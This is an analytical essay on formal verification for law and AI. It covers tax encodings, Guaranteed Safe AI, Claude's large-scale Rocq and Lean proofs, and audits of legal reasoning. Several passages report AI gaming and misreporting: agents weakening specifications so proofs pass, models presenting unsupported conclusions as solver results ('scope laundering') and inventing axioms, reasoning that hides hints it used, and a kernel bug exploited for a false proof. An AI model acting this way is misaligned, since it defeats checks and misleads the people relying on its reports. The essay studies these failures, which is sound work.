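The tax program that Han and colleagues generated has a specification gap in its cap on the deduction for state and local taxes. The code lowers the $40,000 cap by 30 percent of any adjusted gross income above $500,000, but the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 1040)* base the reduction on *modified* adjusted gross income.

A House version of the legislation, reproduced in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Sec 112018 SALT Deduction* (2025), defines "modified" income as adjusted gross income plus any amount excluded under sections 911, 931 or 933 of the tax code, which cover certain income from outside the United States. That version had a lower cap than the law Congress passed, but the IRS worksheet for the final law still adds back these exclusions before applying the 30 percent, according to a summary in the tax-software company OLT's *Tax Deductions*.

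Let *g* be a filer's adjusted gross income and *e* the income she has excluded. For any income figure *m*, define:

Cap(*m*) = max(10,000, 40,000 − 0.30 × max(0, *m* − 500,000))

The law gives her a cap of Cap(*g* + *e*), but the published code calculates Cap(*g*).

Suppose an unmarried American lives in Singapore. Her adjusted gross income is $490,000, mostly from investments, and she has excluded $60,000 of foreign pay. Her modified income is $550,000, so her cap should be:

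40,000 − 0.30 × (550,000 − 500,000) = $25,000

The code compares $490,000 with the threshold, finds no excess and returns $40,000. If she paid $45,000 in state and property taxes, she deducts $15,000 too much. At a marginal tax rate of 35 percent, she underpays by $5,250.

The two formulas differ whenever *e* is above zero, *g* + *e* is above $500,000 and *g* is below $600,000, and the difference can reach $30,000. An engineer could still prove a good deal about the code:

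| Statement about every unmarried filer | Result for the code |
|---|---|
| The cap is never above $40,000 | Provable |
| The cap is never below $10,000 | Provable |
| The cap never rises as adjusted gross income rises | Provable |
| The cap is exactly $10,000 once adjusted gross income reaches $600,000 | Provable |
| The cap equals Cap(*g* + *e*) | False, for example when *g* = 490,000 and *e* = 60,000 |

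These results apply to a version of the code that uses exact numbers. The published Lean function uses floating-point numbers, which store 0.30 only approximately, so even here the engineer would be proving things about a model of the function.

Formal methods can catch this error if someone writes the last statement, because a solver could quickly find a filer like the woman in Singapore. But a person has to read the definition of modified income to write that statement. If a language model misreads the law and writes both the program and its specification, the theorem becomes Cap(*g*) = Cap(*g*), which is trivially true and can't reveal the misreading.

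An engineer can also make the last row provable by assuming that *e* = 0 for every filer, in which case the code matches the law. This assumption is reasonable for a program that rejects anyone with excluded income, but misleading for one that accepts everybody. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken what it has to prove. In their example, a translation tool received the deliberately false statement that if 3 to the power *x* is 5, then 3 to the power (*x* + 2) is 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool restricted *x* to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies the first equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

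A tax authority's own statement of a rule can be faulty too. The IRS's *Changes to the State and Local Tax Deduction Worksheet* replaced part of the 2025 worksheet for Form 1041, the return for estates and trusts, because the earlier version might affect the deduction for some filers with incomes above $500,000. A proof that a program followed the earlier worksheet would still be valid after the correction, even if that worksheet gave some filers the wrong deduction.

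### What proofs about an encoding deliver

Proofs are much more dependable for properties that belong to the encoding itself. Imagine a regulation on permit fees with three rules:

- An applicant under 18 pays nothing.
- An applicant over 18 who is not a student pays $40.
- A student pays $20.

An engineer can ask a solver whether any applicant falls under no rule, and it finds one who is exactly 18 and not a student. Asked whether any applicant owes two different fees, it finds a 17-year-old student who owes nothing under one rule and $20 under another. A reader might notice these problems in three short rules but could easily miss them in 300. Once the agency has settled what non-student 18-year-olds and students under 18 owe, the engineer can prove that every possible applicant owes exactly one fee.

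This proof rules out contradictory outcomes and uncovered cases, but it does not show that the fees are right. If the coder swapped the $20 and $40 fees, the same proof would succeed. The coder might also resolve a real conflict in the law without saying so, and the proof would then make the law look more settled than it is.

**Equivalence of two versions** is useful to prove when an agency replaces an old program. A proof that the new program always gives the same answer as the old one covers rare cases that no test would include, but it also means the new program repeats the old one's mistakes. Such proofs vary greatly in difficulty. Han and colleagues say that most of their equivalence proofs for tax cells were short, and the two functions in their printed example differ only in the name of a counting variable.

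**Consistent application** means that applicants who match in every relevant respect get the same result. An engineer can prove, for example, that changing an applicant's name or postcode never changes the fee. Not every tool can express this property directly, because it compares two applicants. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, cautions that some properties are beyond TLA+, a language for specifying systems. TLA+ formulas describe the sequence of states that one system goes through, so an engineer would have to combine the two applicants into a single system. The proof also covers only what happens after someone has classified the facts. If one official counts evening classes as study and another does not, two identical applicants who take evening classes may pay different fees.

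**Traceable reasons** come from recording which rules produced a result. For the woman in Singapore, the record would show an adjusted gross income of $490,000, a threshold of $500,000 and no reduction. An adviser who knew the definition could see at once that the $60,000 was missing. This makes the record more useful than the result alone, although she has little reason to challenge an error that saves her money.

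### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to apply this kind of proof to AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed building AI systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the outside world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They hoped this would give quantitative guarantees stronger than the evidence from testing, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

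A legal version would use a formula for lawful conduct as the safety specification. It would also need a world model good enough to predict, say, whether publishing a document will damage someone's reputation.

Andrew Dickson criticised the programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody has models of people, societies or living bodies precise enough to support strong guarantees about what an AI will do to them. Complete and current data about the starting conditions would also be hard to gather. The programme's supporters can reply that they explicitly state their guarantees relative to the world model, but anyone who wants to know whether the AI will hurt people still has to judge whether that model is accurate.

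The criticism is weaker where an action's legality depends mainly on digital records. To block payments that the customer hasn't confirmed, a gate needs a model of the account and the payment system, but it can mostly ignore the rest of the world. Compliance with many of the laws that O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to follow, such as those against killing and fraud, depends on much more than digital records.

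By late 2026, finding proofs, the verifier's job, had become far easier, and it had advanced more than the other two parts. Tolmach and Klaus think the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected proofs to become easy to produce. He argued that when a language model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again, so its errors do little harm. He said he would prefer AI-written code with a proof of correctness to handwritten code.

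Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Keles gives the project's size as a billion lines of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

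The property came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many strange inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Anthropic restated the expected result of 239 such tests as theorems stating that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not cover that many inputs. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

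The theorems cover only single-threaded programs compiled for one type of processor, RISC-V, with a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a model of how the Linux operating system behaves. They do not rule out other bugs, so a library could satisfy its theorem and still display every photograph upside down.

This is strong evidence that proving a property now takes little effort, but the project avoided most of the work of deciding which property to prove. "Does not crash" means nearly the same thing for every library, and programmers had already written it into their tests. There is no equally general test for "does not break the law". The closest legal counterparts are internal properties, such as giving every applicant exactly one fee, and these don't cover what the law requires, such as which fee each applicant owes.

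Language models do worse when they have to state the property themselves. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of the statements as well formed, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written by language models. These figures will probably improve, as others have. But nothing can automatically reject a well-formed statement of the wrong law the way Lean can reject a bad proof.

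Trying to write a specification can reveal errors even if nobody relies on the resulting proof. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude formalize one of the company's software packages. According to Tolmach and Klaus, a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. The British Nationality Act project also found a gap in the Act by formalizing it.

### Is one specification easier to correct than many judgements?

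A supporter of encoding can accept all of this and reply that people misread the law too. Thousands of tax preparers each make their own mistakes, while an expert can review the interpretation in a single specification and correct it for everyone.

The reply is strongest when the specification is much smaller than the system. The software that controls a car may be enormous, but a reviewer can understand "speed never exceeds 50 in a built-up area" in a minute, and the proof shows that all of the code satisfies it. Tax calculations benefit much less. A complete specification of the deduction cap is about as long as the function that calculates it, and one for the tax forms would be about as long as the 10,000-line program. Even with a proof that the two match, the reviewer would have almost as much to read as before.

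Even so, correction can make a large difference. Suppose 10,000 people a year file returns that depend on the definition of modified income. If human preparers misread it 5 percent of the time, 500 returns are wrong each year, or 5,000 over ten years. Now suppose everyone uses one program, which has a 5 percent chance of containing the same mistake. If it does, all 10,000 returns are wrong every year until someone fixes it. The expected number of wrong returns depends on how long that takes:

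| Time until someone corrects the program | Expected wrong returns over ten years |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 |
| 5 years | 0.05 × 50,000 = 2,500 |
| Nobody corrects it | 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000 |

If the program and the preparers have equal error rates, the program is better only if someone finds and corrects its mistake. A shared program also makes it possible to recalculate the old returns. However, clients have a reason to ask questions when preparers disagree with one another, and they lose that reason when a program gives them all the same wrong answer.

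The reply also assumes that there is a correct reading to put in the specification. That assumption is fair for modified income, which has a definition, but not for "reasonable excuse", where the legislature wanted someone to judge each case. Putting a single mistaken threshold in the specification would replace many judgements, some of which would have been right.

The flaw in the deduction cap was easy for a reviewer to spot, because the comment above the function marks the income figure as an approximation. Fixing it would take a few more lines of code to add the excluded income. Han and colleagues even chose this function for the excerpt that illustrates their program, and printed it uncorrected.

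## Why checking works in mathematics and how far law resembles it

Mathematicians can rely on a proof that none of them has read, which is roughly what supporters of verified compliance want for law. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and reading it at one line a second without sleeping would take more than six months. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

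### The part that a person has to read

Two of the proof's 175,187 files contain the whole claim, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, and the rest support it. The hypothesis itself takes one line of Mathlib, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces. In ordinary notation, with ζ for the Riemann zeta function, Re(*s*) for the real part of a complex number *s*, and ∉ for "is not one of", it amounts to:

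ζ(*s*) = 0 ∧ *s* ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} ∧ *s* ≠ 1 → Re(*s*) = 1/2

The Lean version has five parts, in this order:

- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number *s*". A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part.
- `riemannZeta s = 0` limits the claim to the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where it equals 0. If the real part of *s* is above 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every other complex number except 1.
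- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, the "trivial" zeros that the hypothesis is not about. The formula has *n* + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0.
- `s ≠ 1` excludes the one point where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of *s* is one half. Since `s.re` is a real number, Lean takes `1 / 2` as a half. Between natural numbers, the same symbols would give 0.

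The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because every function in Lean has to return a value for every input. Dividing by zero gives zero, for example, and `riemannZeta` has an artificial value at 1. Without the condition, the truth of the statement would depend on that value. If it were 0, then 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

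### How mathematicians checked the proof

The certification used four tests that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

The formal statement has to be right, and experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the one in Mathlib. The code also has to compile, meaning Lean processes every file without an error. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.

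The code must also prove that exact statement. A library of 17 million lines could redefine a term somewhere and prove something that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

Finally, every step has to be valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They checked an export that contained only data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

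*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted each of them. A second kernel, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. Lean lets an author add any statement as an axiom, so a cheat could assume the Riemann hypothesis and then cite it. Rubinstein also listed the axioms behind the theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones.

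On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. It was more than 200 times shorter, but the theorem statements were identical, so a person had as much to read as before. Rubinstein ran six checkers on the new version, and all accepted it.

None of this requires anyone to understand the argument. Mathematicians knew that the theorem was true by 22 November, the date of Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers. That draft had 265 pages and still reduced the hypothesis to 13 others that it did not fully prove.

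### Bugs in the checkers

Four months earlier, Lean's kernel had accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that a week-old copy of a second checker, nanoda, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because it reproduced the faulty part of the kernel's design.

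In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. He compares carrying proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car that also fails to start. De Moura answers that the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, so independent checking still works if people keep the checkers up to date.

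Since then, Lean's developers have added a stronger safeguard. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction as long as set theory is consistent. That proof doesn't cover the compiler, so a second version, con-ron, uses a different programming language and compiler. The safeguard is slightly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. Even so, a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past all of these programs to be accepted. Con-leche's developer, Joachim Breitner, also writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs that let false proofs through unless someone asked it to.

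### Mistakes in formal statements

People make far more mistakes in stating theorems than kernels make in checking them. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers:

∀ *a b c n* : ℕ, *n* ≥ 3 → *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

Such errors are common even in collections that researchers use to measure AI systems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40 percent of the formal statements in miniF2F, a set of competition problems. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five benchmarks and their variants. Their programs found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, for instance by producing a counterexample, though some of these are copies of the same problem.

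Experts make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand. They reviewed every statement in depth, but AI models then audited the formal statements and found mistakes in 11 of the 50.

In another seven cases, the published theorem was false as printed because it omitted an assumption. One theorem gives an upper bound on a positive quantity, and the bound contains the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the theorem requires the positive quantity to be no greater than zero. The missing assumption was evidently that ℓ is at least 2.

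Whether a proof follows from its axioms is a question with a ground truth, meaning the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But whether a formal statement means the same as a sentence in a journal depends partly on what the sentence's authors intended. Browning and colleagues formalized what they thought the authors meant, and asked the authors when the meaning was unclear. They thank a dozen mathematicians for answering.

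The translation of a proof can also be unfaithful. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement about a polynomial with a proof that factorized it incorrectly, and asked for that proof in Lean. The model silently corrected the factorization, and Lean accepted the result. They found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. These mismatches leave the written argument unchecked, but they don't cast doubt on the theorem that Lean accepted. An unfaithful translation of the theorem's statement is much worse, because the kernel then certifies the wrong theorem.

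### How mathematicians catch wrong statements

Mathematicians can test a definition by checking its consequences. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so a correct `riemannZeta` must give π²/6 at *s* = 2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the theory of these functions was added to Mathlib, along with a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers. That proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been wrong.

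A reader can also replace a definition with an equivalent one that is easier to trust. Apart from the artificial value at 1, only one function agrees with the sum wherever the real part of *s* is above 1 and is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Once Lean has checked that `riemannZeta` has these two properties, a reader who knows they determine the function can ignore how Mathlib constructs it.

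These tests matter more when a statement needs many definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Buzzard estimates that stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. A reviewer could at least have Lean count the elements of each exceptional group and check, for instance, that the smallest has 7,920.

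Buzzard considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But some errors make a statement easier to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem that required a pattern to have no period shorter than *N*. In the Lean version, 0 was a period of every pattern, so no pattern met the requirement and any conclusion followed from it.

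Mathematicians also rely on consensus among experts. Many people use Mathlib's definitions for different purposes, so an error in a definition is likely to cause trouble for somebody.

### How much of a legal encoding is specification

A proof checker saves the reader only the work of checking the proof. Someone still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with their source.

| Formal text | What a person has to compare with its source | What the checker takes over |
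|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | One line and the Mathlib definitions it uses | 17 million lines of proof, later 76,000 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions | The proof |
| British Nationality Act | About 500 rules | Nothing, since there was no proof |
| US tax forms | More than 10,000 lines | Short proofs that sampled functions match a reference program |

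Each of the 500 rules in the nationality program is a claim about what some part of the Act means. Most of them do not follow from the others, so a kernel could not confirm them, and a person has to read all 500.

Legal rules are also harder to test by their consequences. A wrong definition in mathematics tends to contradict something mathematicians already know, but a coder who swaps two permit fees while encoding a regulation creates no contradiction, because the legislature could have set them either way. The error can be found only by comparing the code with the regulation or with something calculated from the regulation.

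### Authority, amendment and timing

Two mathematicians who prefer different definitions of a term can both prove theorems using their own. A court has to choose one reading for the parties in front of it, and that reading then has legal force. Philosophers disagree about whether a hard case has a right answer before the court rules, but even if it does, a verifier has no way to look it up.

A court may also rule after the act. Suppose a shop's AI agent sends customer records to a contractor in March, with a proof that the transfer complies with the encoded ban on selling them. In November a court holds that the ban covers exchanges of this kind. Under that ruling, the March transfer was unlawful, even though the proof is still valid. Mathematicians also learn some answers late, but their decisions don't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, whereas the court could have ruled the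 other way.

The Riemann hypothesis has meant the same thing since 1859, whereas a legislature can amend a tax limit every year. The closest equivalent to an amendment in formal mathematics is a change to the library that proofs rely on. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Lean and Mathlib develop so quickly that benchmarks can stop compiling within months. These failures are a nuisance, but they alert the people who maintain the benchmarks. When a court narrows a term in a statute, an old encoding of the statute still runs as before, so no error alerts its maintainers to the change.

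### Partial ground truth in law

Law does have some settled answers. If a country's highest court has decided a case, an encoding that gives the opposite result on the same facts is wrong for as long as the decision stands. Regulations also contain official examples. The US regulation on understated tax includes one that calculates an understatement of $8,163 from a taxpayer's figures, so a program that gets a different amount from the same figures has a fault. The IRS also issues rulings to individual taxpayers on transactions they are still planning, though other taxpayers cannot cite those rulings as precedent.

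Law has an advantage over mathematics in that courts have the authority to settle what an old statute means. Nobody has that authority over an unclear sentence in an old mathematics paper whose author is dead.

But these answers cover few cases. An encoding with 12 yes-or-no conditions has 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations of facts. Fifty official examples, each with a different combination, would cover about 1.2 percent of them. A mathematician can determine the zeta function everywhere from its values in one region, because a theorem guarantees that only one function fits. There is no such theorem for statutes. A precedent extends to similar cases, but somebody has to decide which cases are similar. Officials may also decline to help, as the French authorities did when Merigoux asked about tenants who share a bedroom.

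A better reply is that much administrative law is arithmetic, and that legal philosophers mostly study cases a benefits office rarely sees. This seems right, since most wage earners' tax depends on undisputed rates, thresholds and amounts. Completed returns provide expected answers for checking many of these calculations, but errors in the forms and software used to prepare the returns can carry over into those answers.

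### The areas of law closest to mathematics

Tax on ordinary wages, fixed benefit rates, court fees and filing deadlines are the parts of law closest to mathematics in having answers to check against. The legislature sets the numbers, amendments usually take effect on a known date, and the same calculations recur so often that official examples cover a large share of real cases.

Simple limits on a large system resemble the Riemann hypothesis in a different way, because the statement is short but the proof may be very long. Examples are the speed limit for a self-driving car and a rule that an agent must never send a payment the customer has not confirmed. Here the checker spares people most of the reading, but they still have to make sure that the limit is current and that the system receives the right facts.

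A speed limit is probably the closest legal counterpart to Mathlib's one-line statement, because it is short and its number is settled. Negligence, fair dealing and constitutional rights resemble it much less, because courts decide much of what they require case by case. Criminal law, which the law-following AI proposal puts near the top of its list, is mixed. The ban on killing is clear in most situations, but its exceptions include self-defence, which in many places depends on whether the force was reasonable.

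## Auditing a formal proof compared with auditing written legal reasoning

A company that wants its AI agent to follow a contract or statute can have a language model read the text, apply it and write out its reasons, as a lawyer would in a memo. The text then does not need to be encoded, and an auditor checks the memo instead of a set of formulas.

### One clause, two audits

In a non-disclosure agreement, a party promises to keep another's information secret. Some of these agreements cover information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". If an engineer describes a new product to a supplier over lunch, does such an agreement cover what she said?

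If a clause protects information disclosed in any way, a lawyer would probably say that it covers spoken information, because speech is a way of disclosing information. Another lawyer would audit that answer by reading the first lawyer's memo and the rest of the agreement, where a different clause might protect spoken information only if someone confirms it in writing within 30 days.

A solver needs formulas. Let Disclosed(*x*) mean that one party disclosed information *x* to the other, Spoken(*x*) that someone from one party said *x* in the other's hearing, and Covered(*x*) that the agreement protects *x*. The clause, *P*, and the lawyer's conclusion, *H*, become:

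*P*: for every *x*, Disclosed(*x*) → Covered(*x*)

*H*: for every *x*, Spoken(*x*) → Covered(*x*)

To test whether *H* follows from *P*, the solver looks for a situation in which *P* is true and *H* is false. It finds one, a piece of information that someone spoke but that counts as neither disclosed nor covered. No formula connects speech with disclosure, so *H* does not follow. It does follow once someone adds an assumption:

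*A*: for every *x*, Spoken(*x*) → Disclosed(*x*)

*A* is not always true, even though it looks too obvious to write down. For example, if the supplier overheard the engineer talking to a colleague in a lift, it is debatable whether anyone disclosed anything to him. The lawyer would probably have skipped this question in the memo, but the solver's result means someone has to address it.

A coder can also build the assumption into a definition. If Disclosed(*x*, *f*) means that someone disclosed *x* in form *f*, and speech is one of the forms, then the clause covers speech without a separate assumption, so no list of assumptions would mention it. An auditor therefore has to read the definitions as well as the listed assumptions.

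| | Formal proof | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor reads | The formulas, the assumptions and the meaning of each term | The memo and the texts it relies on |
| What a machine can check | Whether the conclusion follows from the formulas | Whether quotations are accurate and cited cases exist |
| Who is competent | Someone who understands both logic and contracts, or a lawyer and a programmer together | A lawyer |
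| Main cost | A careful review of the encoding, then mostly the facts of each case | A new reading of every memo |
| Errors likely to stay hidden | A mistranslation, or an assumption built into a term | A missing step, or a stated reason that did not produce the answer |

### The contract study

The clause about form comes from *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, June 2026). The study started with ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a contract passage with a statement, and a label records whether the passage supports the statement (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

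The researchers relabelled 400 examples by a stricter test, under which a passage entails a statement only if the statement must be true whenever the passage is, without relying on legal background or business practice. They changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. By this test, the clause about form is neutral on whether confidential information may include spoken information. The researchers also added slightly altered statements that do pass the test, such as "confidential information may include *recorded* information", bringing the total to 610 examples.

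Two annotators agreed on 81.0 percent of the labels. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement that would occur by chance, here about 49 percent:

(0.81 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.627

People with training in formal reasoning disagreed about when a conclusion needs an extra assumption, even though they were applying a strict definition. Most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed or remained open, and a logician settled them.

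Five language models then labelled the examples in four ways. In the first, they answered directly from the annotators' guidelines. In the second, they answered from a longer prompt that guided them through formalization. In the third, they translated each example into formulas and predicted the solver's result. In the fourth, the researchers ran the solver, Z3, on the translations. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, and its last column gives the share of translations that never produced a usable program.

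| Model | Plain answer | Longer prompt | Model reasons over formulas | Solver runs on formulas | No usable program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

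A program that always chose the most common label would score 48 percent. Reasoning over formulas helped only three of the five models, and only Claude improved by much, although Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. The solver's scores are low partly because some programs failed. DeepSeek's 45.3 percent counts every failed program as a wrong answer, but the solver was right about 59 percent of the time when the program worked.

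For Claude, the paper's figures are inconsistent about whether the solver or the model reasoning on its own was more accurate. The reported scores are 74.5 percent for the solver and 83.0 percent for the model alone. But the paper's breakdown of the solver's errors adds up to 12.0 percent of examples, not 25.5, which would give the solver a score of 88 percent.

When Claude answered directly, it treated 20.3 percent of all examples as entailed when they were labeled neutral. The share fell to 8.9 percent when it reasoned over formulas and to 3.9 percent when the solver ran. A model tends to add assumptions without stating them, while the solver adds none.

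These scores measure agreement with strict logic, not skill in contract law. A model loses a mark in this study if its answer is that the agreement covers the lunch conversation, though most lawyers would agree with that answer.

### Formal results that nobody derived

When the models reported what the solver would conclude, they often gave "entailment" or "contradiction" for formulas on which the real solver returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering, meaning that a model reaches a conclusion informally and presents it as the result of a formal derivation. The rate of scope laundering ranged from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 percent for Qwen. Excluding unusable formulas lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6 percent.

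For the clause about form, a model might write down *P* and *H*, leave out *A*, and report that the solver found *H* to follow, even though nobody had derived it. A lawyer would accept the conclusion, and the formulas would make it look more rigorous than it would in a memo.

An auditor can catch a misreported result with little effort by running the solver again. A company can prevent the problem by taking the result directly from the solver, not the model's report, as the gates that rely on Lean's kernel do.

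Invented axioms are harder to catch. One passage in the study required each party to return materials on request, and the statement was about keeping some information afterwards. The model's translation added permissions, duties to return things and obligations that outlast the agreement, none of which were in the passage. Rerunning the solver on the same axioms gives the same answer, so someone has to compare each axiom with the contract to find the invented ones.

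### How well people review formulas

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do this kind of review. They showed 62 people formulas that restricted a robot's movements in a game of capture the flag. For each formula, participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some would lose, or no plan was possible. They were right 45 percent of the time on average, compared with about 33 percent for random guessing.

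Participants tended to approve what they saw. When a formula allowed the robot's team to lose, their answers were wrong more often than right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were also overconfident. Presenting the formulas as indented English or as a decision tree made no measurable difference, which is a discouraging sign for having lawyers review an encoding from a plain-language version. However, robot puzzles differ greatly from contract clauses, and the training was short.

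Experienced reviewers do better but still miss errors. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a researcher who knew Lean reviewed 300 reference problems, each with a description, a specification and a program. The review and attempts to prove the programs correct together found errors in 22 of the problems. Of 14 errors in specifications, only three were found by both methods, and the review missed two that were found only when a proof failed.

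Language models can help find faulty specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an AI audit flagged 80 of 161 reference specifications as faulty, including 21 that misstated the task. But a person still has to check the flags. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that models flagged most of the faulty statements in their benchmarks but also many sound ones.

Translation into formal language is improving quickly. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. An older model, GPT-5.2, graded the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and rejected 54. A closer review classified only four of those as translation errors, and most of the others were the grader's mistakes.

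Pairs of human reviewers in the same study agreed on 76 to 91 percent of cases. One dispute was over whether a translation states a property if a term's definition already includes it. The question about the non-disclosure agreement is much the same, since it depends on whether "disclosed" already includes speech.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Any lawyer can read a model's memo, but the memo shows how the model reached its answer only if the reasons it gives are the ones that mattered. In April 2025, Anthropic described a test in which researchers give a model a hint about the answer to a question and check whether its written reasoning mentions using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25 percent of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), a follow-up on newer models.

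According to the overview in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model's written steps tend to be faithful if it could not do the task without them, but models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Whether a clause covers speech is a one-step question that a model can probably answer without writing anything, so its memo on that question deserves less trust than its working on a long tax calculation.

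Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, applied a similar idea to law by keeping the facts of a case fixed and changing the legal authority. In their illustration, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. A model should find a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but not of Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment.

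Seven models named the correct legal authority in 66.7 to 100 percent of their answers. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, changing the authority changed the verdict only 30.0 to 76.7 percent of the time. Some of the unchanged verdicts were right, because the same facts can violate two articles or neither.

The researchers also isolated 12 contract cases in which the right answer was yes for one obligation and no for the other. The models gave different answers for the two obligations in 50.0 to 66.7 percent of these cases, so they got one obligation wrong in at least a third of them. They may have misread the contract rather than ignored the clause they named. The sample was also very small, and the models were much smaller than today's best. But an auditor who assumed that a model had applied the right clause because it named it would often have been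 wrong.

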